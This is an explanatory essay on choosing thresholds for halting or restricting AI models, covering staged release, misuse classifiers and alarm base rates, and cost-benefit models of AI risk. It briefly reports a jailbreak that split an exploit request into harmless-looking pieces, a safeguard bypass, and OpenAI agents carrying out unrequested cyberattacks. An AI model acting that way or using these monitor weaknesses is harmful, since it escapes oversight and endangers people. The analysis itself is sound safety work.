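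When a developer releases many models, the acceptable chance of missing a danger in each one can become very small. To keep the chance of any missed danger over 50 models below 1%, a developer can allow a chance of 0.02% per model. If 10% of models are dangerous, the test can then miss only 0.2% of the dangerous ones. With the 20-task hacking test, this requires a cutoff of 2, which halts 61% of acceptable models. With 40 tasks, the developer can use a cutoff of 7 and halt 10%.

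*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers the extreme case of an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself. A gate accepts or rejects each change, and its miss rates over all the changes may add up to no more than 1, so each of N changes can have a miss rate of 1/N. With a d′ of 1, the gate would accept about 7 of 50 acceptable changes, 18 of 1,000 and 87 of a million. Scrivens proposes instead a gate that accepts a change only with a mathematical proof of its safety, which adds nothing to the total miss rate. Scrivens demonstrated this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and at the largest scale the guarantee depended on estimated quantities. The calculation also assumes that the tests never improve, so it is a reason to invest in better tests as well as in proofs.

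### What staged release needs

A developer that gradually gives more people access to an AI system can learn from real use before a missed danger reaches everyone. This works best if each stage provides a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. The model would probably have passed the original tests again.

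Each stage also has to be large enough to reveal the danger. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, and on average three such failures will happen in that time. Limited release is therefore a reasonable way to find failures that do bearable harm, but an unacceptable one for finding out whether a model will help someone cause a pandemic. The number of users can also be a poor measure of exposure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, where a model may have few users but a lot of access to the company's computers.

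Finding a danger reduces harm only if the developer can still act on it. Suppose a limited release exposes 1% of eventual users to a dangerous model and has an 80% chance of revealing the danger. If harm is proportional to use and the developer withdraws the model whenever it finds the danger, the expected harm falls to about 21% of what an immediate general release would cause. If the developer can't withdraw the model, the expected harm doesn't fall. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends pairing small first rollouts with automatic triggers for reversing them, which makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result once customers depend on the model.

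Publishing a model's weights removes this option, so it should be the last stage. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, whose developer, Z.AI, co-wrote their framework. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But a safe period on a company's servers is weak evidence that the published weights will be safe, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to try this retraining themselves before publication and to judge the most dangerous version they can produce.

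## Warnings from monitors that run continuously

A developer that sells access to a model usually monitors how people use it. Smaller automated systems called classifiers score each request or conversation and raise an alarm when the score reaches a cutoff. A classifier may score millions of requests a day, and because nearly all of them are harmless, even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms.

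Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is true. In general,

share of alarms that are true = detection rate × base rate / (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

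Catching the one remaining dangerous request would hardly change this share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about 9%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to about 50%.

A cutoff can be right even when most of its alarms are false. Under the action threshold, the developer should still block every flagged request if letting a dangerous one through is more than about 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

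### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

In early 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may help with. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

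*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so chance could easily have moved the figure by a third in either direction. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about one alarm in 40 would be for a real jailbreak at these rates.

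*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the older design with three newer ones. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column counts the attacks that worked on more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Serious jailbreaks found |
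|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one for suspicious cases | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A probe is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The model computes that activity anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation. Anthropic puts the extra computation for the whole final system at roughly 1%.

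The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less compute. Anthropic describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison, so the drop from that rate is about a third. The evidence of greater robustness is also weaker than it looks. If the final system were as easy to break as the older design, 198,000 independent attempts would still produce at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time.

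The 0.05% of requests that the system blocked includes any dangerous ones it was right to block. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, at most a fifth of the blocked requests can be dangerous.

### A wider margin for a more capable model

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Its classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin means a lower cutoff for blocking, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this model's margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

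In biology, Anthropic at first blocked almost every query. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology interventions by about 85%. Anthropic checked that it still generally intervenes on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, but reports no miss rate for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a higher cutoff.

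Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the classifiers got the maximum score on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. One outside team, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked harmless, and obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Lowering the cutoff enough to stop this would also block many ordinary requests that resemble the pieces of the attack.

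*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer monitor, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversations it missed. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and Anthropic reports that the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

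### Setting a cutoff from a risk budget

A developer can also choose a cutoff based on the error rate it will accept. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* does this with a limit on the false omission rate, the share of allowed requests that are harmful. Allowing every request that scores below 0.05 is a shortcut for meeting a 5% limit, but it is reliable only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities.

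The paper instead uses a method called *Learn Then Test*. Before looking at a fresh set of labelled examples, the developer lists possible cutoffs in a fixed order, for instance from strictest to loosest. Starting with the first cutoff, the developer counts the examples it would let through and how many of them are harmful. The developer then calculates the probability of seeing so few harmful examples if the true share were equal to the budget. If that probability is 10% or less, the cutoff passes and the developer tests the next one. The developer stops at the first failure and uses the loosest cutoff that passed.

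With a 5% limit on harmful examples and 200 examples let through, a cutoff passes if at most five of them are harmful. If no cutoff passes, the system blocks everything. The chance of accepting any cutoff that exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

The paper tested nine scoring systems on six datasets, four about harmful content or unsafe behaviour and two about whether documents were relevant. Treating scores as probabilities exceeded the budget in 42% of the settings in which the error could be measured, once by 73 percentage points. Choosing whichever cutoff did best on the labelled examples exceeded it in 52%, though usually only slightly. *Learn Then Test* exceeded it in 7.8%, and never by more than 3.5 points. But at a 5% budget it found an acceptable cutoff for only 10 of 47 combinations of system and dataset, and would have blocked everything in the others.

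Dangerous requests are much rarer in real traffic than in these datasets, where 44% to 67% of the test examples were harmful or relevant. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer could let every request through and still meet a 5% budget. A budget of one in 100,000 would be more useful, but to show that the cutoff meets it, the developer would have to label about 230,000 requests that the cutoff lets through and find none harmful.

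Limiting the miss rate is more practical. If a monitor flags all of 45 known dangerous requests, the developer can be 90% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar ones. Testers can easily write 45 such requests.

Both calculations assume that future requests resemble the labelled ones, but attackers look for new methods when the old ones stop working, as the Fable 5 bypass illustrates. The false omission rate also rises if dangerous requests become more common, even when the classifier performs as before. The paper therefore recommends periodic recalibration or methods that adapt to such changes.

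### When people stop responding to alarms

Some monitors block requests automatically, while others alert a person who decides what to do. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how engineers in safety-related workplaces usually set cutoffs very low to avoid missing critical events, so most alarms are false. Operators may then trust the alarms less, react more slowly and respond less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

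The size of this effect varies between studies. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that often gave false alarms, and one in which they may also have responded more slowly to critical events. Other studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A developer would therefore need to measure how its own reviewers respond, for example by slipping known dangerous cases into their queue.

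Reducing false alarms can lead people to trust a monitor too much. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting on an alarm, from reliance, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as taking the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable. In one study it cites, people noticed more of an aid's failures when the aid was less reliable, but still detected fewer errors than people working without one.

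Ignored alarms add to the monitor's own misses:

true miss rate = 1 − detection rate × share of true alarms that people act on.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with two settings of a mine-detection aid, both with a d′ of about 2 and an accuracy of 83%. The cautious setting raises false alarms in 24% of trials without a mine and misses 10% of mines, while the other raises false alarms in 12% and misses 22%. The cautious setting is much better at preventing missed mines if people act on every alarm, but it loses that advantage if they ignore just over 13% of its true alarms and none of the other setting's true alarms. Half of the trials contained a mine, so 79% of the cautious setting's alarms were true. People who review alarms about misuse may find that only one in a hundred is true, which gives them far more reason to stop paying attention.

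Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose a monitor handles a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and a team can investigate 2,000 of its alarms a day, picked at random. If the scores for safe and dangerous requests follow bell curves of equal width, the 99% monitor has a d′ of about 4.65. Moving its cutoff gives these results.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Dangerous requests flagged | Dangerous requests investigated | True miss rate |
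|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| 1% | 10,100 | 99 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 94 | 94 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 180 | 82 | 82 | 18% |

Lowering the cutoff catches more of the dangerous requests until there are more alarms than the team can investigate. Lowering it further increases both false alarms and missed dangers, so it can't be justified however much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. An evaluator who calculates the best cutoff from the monitor's error rates alone would set it too low for this team, especially if a missed danger would be very harmful.

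### Graded warnings and second checks

The team in the table does badly at the lower cutoffs because it picks alarms at random. If it investigated the 2,000 highest-scoring alarms instead, it would reach about 96 of the 100 dangerous requests, even with a false-alarm rate of 1% or 10%. The self-assessment method allows this ranking because it produces a priority score for human review. Ranking helps only if the most dangerous cases tend to get high scores, so the 94% detection rate for high-priority conversations is more relevant than the overall 78%.

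The response to a flagged request can also vary in severity. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system sends it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm and the developer can justify a lower cutoff. But Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interruptions.

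A second check can remove most false alarms before anyone sees them. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the 99% monitor but makes independent mistakes. If it checks everything the first monitor flags, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain out of a million requests. The share of alarms that are true rises from 1% to about half, while the miss rate rises only from 1% to 2%.

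Cunningham and colleagues' final system works in a similar way. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which clears more than 99% of what it receives. The second stage can't catch anything that the probe lets through, so the probe needs a low cutoff. The two stages also need to make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

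When a person does the second check, how they use the machine's output can affect how much they miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* studied people searching for rare cancers with an aid that marked suspicious areas. When the marks appeared automatically, participants relied on them too heavily. Participants who used the aid to confirm their own search missed 21% of cancers, compared with 32% for those who used it interactively, and they raised no more false alarms. These figures come from two separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The result suggests that teams reviewing possible misuse could have reviewers judge some conversations before seeing the monitor's score.

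## Estimating the cost of a wrongful halt and of a missed danger

Most of the cutoffs so far depend on a cost ratio, which the examples assumed to be 10, 100 or 1,000. To estimate it, an evaluator has to list the losses from each error compared with the right decision and express them in one unit, such as lives or money. Kaivanto doubts that anyone can do this credibly for general-purpose models. But medical researchers have done it for drugs, and economists have tried it for AI as a whole.

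### What belongs in each cost

A wrongful halt deprives people of the model's benefits, the largest of which may be medical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). If a halt caused a month's delay in treatments that would prevent 1% of those deaths, about 50,000 more people would die. However, few individual models can have that large an effect, and new treatments have to go through long clinical trials no matter when the model arrives.

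A halt also delays defensive uses, such as finding software flaws before criminals do, and it may let a less careful developer take the lead. Bostrom, a philosopher, lists other ways an industry-wide pause could backfire. Work may move underground or into the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that progress is more sudden once it ends. A pause expected to be short may become permanent.

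He also warns that if people decide a pause was pointless, they will be less willing to pause later. This cost is unusual because it grows with the cost of a missed danger. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that the developer will act on a true warning about its next model by one percentage point, and 10% of models are dangerous. Each false alarm then adds a 0.1% chance of a missed danger. If a missed danger is R times as bad as the direct cost of a false alarm, the corrected cost ratio is

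R / (1 + 0.001 × R).

This ratio is 500 when R is 1,000 and only about 990 when R is 100,000, and it can never exceed 1,000. The one percentage point is an invented figure, but any loss of credibility caps the cost ratio at some level.

A missed danger causes direct harm, such as deaths, theft and damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some harm, such as deaths, is irreversible, whereas a developer can still release a model that it wrongly halted. Evaluators should therefore count the losses from a false alarm only until someone is likely to correct it, and treat irreversible harm as permanent.

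A disaster can also cause a backlash in which governments restrict harmless systems along with dangerous ones. But a small incident may do some good by making people more careful. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The attacks hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting AI progress to slow down.

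### When a rival would cause the same harm

Halting a model prevents only the harm that nobody else would cause. If rivals would cause a share s of the same harm anyway, the halt prevents the remaining 1 − s, and the cost of a missed danger shrinks in proportion. If s is 90%, a cost ratio of 100 falls to 10, and the action threshold rises from 1% to 9%.

The same correction applies to the benefits. If users could get a share b of them from rivals, a false alarm costs only 1 − b as much, so

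corrected cost ratio = R × (1 − s) / (1 − b).

Say the harm from a missed danger is 100 times the benefit lost in a wrongful halt. If rivals would cause 90% of that harm and supply 80% of that benefit anyway, the ratio falls only to 50. If the two shares are equal, it doesn't change. A developer that cites its rivals' dangerous models as a reason to release its own should also admit that its customers would lose little if it withheld the model.

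The share s depends on the type of harm. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model, so once any developer has released one, another adds little. But if the harm is a model escaping control, each new model adds its own risk, and s may be close to zero. A halt can also give defenders time. If a rival is six months behind, it delays most of the harm by six months, which defenders can use to repair vulnerable software.

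The correction is risky because s is a forecast of other people's decisions, and they may be making the same forecast. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each divides its cost ratio by ten because it believes the others would cause 90% of the harm anyway. If all five then release, they cause harm that they could have prevented entirely by halting together. A developer that halts publicly may persuade others to halt too, which lowers s. But if its customers move to a much less careful rival, s can exceed 1, which means the halt increases the harm. Anthropic's safety policy makes some allowance for what rivals do.

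### Error limits for drugs, disease by disease

Drug regulators make the same two errors and have much better data on the harm each one causes. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which error limits the US regulator, the FDA, would use if it weighed these harms separately for each disease. In their analysis, a missed danger means approving a drug that has side effects but no benefit, and a false alarm means rejecting a drug that works.

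They put both costs on a scale from 0, full health, to 1, death. The severity of a disease is

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease),

where a year with a mild disability counts for less than a year with a serious one. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 on average, so for pancreatic cancer, approving a useless drug is about a tenth as bad as rejecting one that works. For prostate cancer it is 1.4 times as bad.

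Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted the harm done while a trial runs. Patients in the trial may be taking a useless drug, and a larger trial makes everyone else wait longer for a good one. They assumed that half of all drugs work and found the trial size and cutoff with the lowest expected cost. The cost ratios in this table follow from their severity scores.

| Disease | Severity | Cost ratio | Best limit on approving useless drugs | Working drugs approved |
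|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 0.39 | 5.1% | 98.5% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the best limits at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the usual limit of 2.5% for every disease is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

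The high limits depend on a generous assumption in the 2015 model, which counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. If a working drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two errors would be about equally bad, and the best limit in the same model would fall from 27.9% to about 3.5%. The best limit is also sensitive to the base rate, and would rise to 51.2% if 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked instead of 50%. Limits this loose are also open to the objection, raised by Bates and colleagues, that companies would start submitting drugs they know to be worthless.

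Researchers can also ask patients how they weigh the errors. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) did this for a heart-failure device and got a limit of 3.2%, close to the usual limit.

A common explanation for strict limits is that regulators try hardest to avoid visible errors. A harmful drug has identifiable victims, and the public blames whoever approved it. Patients who die because a regulator rejected a good drug usually never learn that it would have saved them. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that current standards give more weight to avoiding useless drugs than to approving good ones, but they find this caution understandable because some harmful drugs still reach the market. The FDA still starts from a fixed error limit. The first method its January 2026 guidance proposes for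 designing Bayesian trials is to calibrate them to the conventional error rate, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment.

An AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious, because nobody can identify the people a halted model would have helped. A developer has the opposite bias, because a halt visibly reduces its own income, while most victims of a missed danger are outside the company.

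### Economic growth against extinction

The most careful attempts to price AI's dangers against its benefits concern AI as a whole. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economist at Stanford, imagines a technology that raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year but may kill everyone at the moment people start using it. The highest risk worth taking is

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI),

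which is an action threshold for extinction. The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones describes this with a number γ, and above a γ of 1 the welfare from a year of consumption c is

ū − c^(1 − γ) / (γ − 1).

Welfare never rises above the ceiling ū, however rich people become. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, because Americans spend about $40,000 a year and economists value a year of life at about $250,000.

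He compares using AI with giving it up forever, but a halt is usually temporary. The last two columns of this table instead apply his formulas to a one-year halt on all AI that would remove the danger completely.

| γ | Never using AI, no medical benefit | Never using AI, death rate halved | One-year halt, no medical benefit | One-year halt, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 0.70% | 1.1% |
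| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.19% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 0.11% | 0.58% |

With a γ of 2 and no medical benefit, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% if the only alternative is to live without AI. But a year's delay loses only about 4% of the total gain from AI, so society should halt for a year at any risk above 0.19%. The cost ratio is about 20 in the first case and 520 in the second. Citing the 4.9% as the risk that a developer may take with its next model misapplies it.

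Medical benefits raise the thresholds so much because longer lives aren't limited by the ceiling on consumption. They are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. In a simpler model he considers, the danger accumulates for as long as people use AI. With a γ of 1 and a risk of 1% a year, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both rates for illustration, and nobody can estimate such a risk to within a factor of two.

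### Years of life against extinction

Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption, and considers only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, gives a longer expected life than never launching it if

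(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97% is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's figure also compares launching AI with never launching it. People with 40 years left have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year, so if waiting a year would make the launch safe, Bostrom's assumptions favour waiting at any risk above about 2.4%. That threshold is still far higher than Jones's, but the two disagree much less about a one-year halt than about never using AI. When the alternative is never using AI, the ratio of the cost of a missed danger to the cost of a wrongful halt is 0.03 on Bostrom's figures and as high as 52 on Jones's, about 1,750 times as much. For a one-year halt, the ratios are 41 and at most about 910, which differ by a factor of 22.

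In Bostrom's simplest model of how long to wait, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shortest when safety research is either so fast that it soon removes most of the risk or so slow that waiting is pointless. A more detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once people can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

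He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A single pass is very weak evidence, because a system with a 20% risk is 89% as likely to pass as one with a 10% risk. Even so, people do better by launching early after repeated passes and waiting after failures than by fixing a date in advance.

### Why the answers differ

Discounting the future strongly affects the choice between now and never, because most of the benefits come late. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's simple model gives a limit of about 44% instead of 97%. The threshold for a one-year halt stays at about 2.4%, because the delay and the danger both affect the same discounted future. People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and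 dying at once, and when he allows for this, the best delays become somewhat longer.

Jones and Bostrom also disagree about whose welfare to count. Jones includes people not yet born, although he discounts their welfare, while Bostrom leaves them out. This makes a large difference, because people who do not yet exist lose everything in an extinction and very little from a delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. Bostrom says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned a second analysis on minimising existential risk but set it aside. He adds that his results don't by themselves imply any policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which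 he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

Both calculations depend on what would happen without AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds economic growth from other sources, which weakens the case for taking large risks. It also allows for pauses to do safety work. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that such pauses were worthwhile in some cases.

The most important disagreement for anyone deciding about a halt may be how much safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains, so the first year lowers the risk by two percentage points. On Bostrom's simple assumptions, that reduction is hardly worth the deaths during the wait, so people should launch AI almost at once. With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, they should wait about six years if AI would halve the death rate, and about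 twelve if it would bring no medical benefit. If research did not reduce the risk, no temporary halt would be worthwhile in either model.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't say by how much.

### When the loss is extinction

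As a missed danger gets worse relative to a false alarm, the action threshold, 1/(1 + R), approaches zero. Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad should therefore halt any system with any chance of causing it, and no test can reduce that chance to zero. As with the hacking test, the test result stops affecting the decision long before the harm becomes infinite.

This reasoning fails if halting also carries some risk of extinction. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so only the probabilities can be compared. If releasing a model has a 0.1% chance of leading to extinction, and halting it has a 0.2% chance because a reckless rival would take the lead, a decision-maker who treats extinction as an infinite loss should release the model.

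Kaivanto links infinite costs to "protected values", which people refuse to trade against anything else. He finds such values in the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, and in versions of the innovation principle that treat any obstacle to progress as intolerable. If one side regards missed dangers as infinitely bad and the other regards false alarms the same way, no test result can bring them closer to agreement.

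Unlimited benefits lead to an equally extreme conclusion. If γ is 1 or less and AI would immediately bring infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable under Jones's formula, a result he calls unappealing. If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, so the acceptable risk falls to 7.1%, even for infinite consumption.

The value placed on the future also needs a limit. When Jones lets the discount rate fall towards zero and assumes no medical benefit, the acceptable risk also falls to zero, because an endless future is at stake. But if AI would halve the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%, since every later generation would also live longer. Whether counting future people favours caution therefore depends on whether AI would improve their lives or only risk preventing them from existing.

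Discounting the future or capping its value restores a trade-off, but the threshold then depends on a number nobody can measure. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the distant future, because the argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They also think governments don't need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

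Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. He assumes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade. If people also count one future generation as large as the present one, the figure is 29.5%.

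In 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions but placed no value on future generations, Jones found that the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. In a third of them, the best amount was nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. A developer or government that can spend money to reduce a system's risk may not have to choose between halting the system and accepting its full risk.

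### Which inputs move the ratio most

The first row of this table uses Jones's model with a γ of 2 and no medical benefit, and assumes that halting all AI for one year would remove a danger of extinction. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Change | Cost ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 520 |
| AI would also halve the death rate | 150 |
| Extra consumption keeps more of its value (γ of about 1) | 140 |
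| Rivals would cause 90% of the harm anyway, but supply none of the benefits | 52 |
| The halt is permanent | 20 |
| The halt lasts one month | 6,200 |
| People discount the future at 0.1% a year instead of 2% | 8,900 |
| The danger would kill 1% of people instead of everyone | 4 |

The size of the harm changes the ratio most, followed by the length of the halt and the weight people give to the future. The value of extra consumption and the medical benefits, which take up much of the economic debate, each change it by less than a factor of four.

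The decision-maker can choose only the length and scope of the halt. In this model, a year without AI progress would cost Americans about $9 trillion, far more than the damage from Amodei's botnet, so halting all AI for a year would not be justified even if such an attack were certain. But suppose a single model provides 1% of AI's benefits, and a one-month halt would be enough to fix the problem. The halt would cost about $7.5 billion. If the botnet would do $300 billion of damage, the cost ratio is about 39, and the developer should halt the model if the chance of such an attack is above 2.5%.

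## The thresholds that AI developers and governments apply

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm a system may cause, as in "halt the model if the chance of a $300 billion attack is above 2.5%." AI developers rarely publish risk thresholds. Their safety frameworks mostly contain capability thresholds, which limit what a system can do before the developer has to add safeguards or stop.

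Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. OpenAI puts models in categories such as High and Critical.

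### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

Suppose a company adopts a risk threshold: its model may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over a thousand people. To apply it, the company has to estimate how many people would try to use the model for such an attack, what share of them would get past the safeguards, and how much the model would raise each one's chance of success. With 20 attempts a year, 1% getting past the safeguards and a 0.05-point rise in the chance of success, the added risk is

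20 × 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.0001,

which is exactly at the limit. If each of the three inputs is ten times higher, the risk is about 10%, a thousand times the limit. Nobody has the data to rule out either set of figures. Laboratory tests can say something about the third input and red-teaming about the second, but the number of attackers is mostly guesswork.

A capability threshold depends only on the part of the risk that testers can measure. It also lets a developer plan safeguards before it has a model that needs them. Companies probably also use capability thresholds to avoid publishing how many deaths they would tolerate, which a risk threshold would require.

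Whoever sets a threshold makes some assumption about attackers and safeguards, and the threshold stays the same even if the number of attackers grows tenfold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons specifies the size of the harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse) and the attackers (a team with millions of dollars), but no probability.

Crossing a capability threshold doesn't usually halt a model either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classifies Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards. Google's rule is similar. Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that if a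 model reached a critical level without appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". The decision to halt therefore depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is a judgement about risk. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges this by adding "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its assessments.

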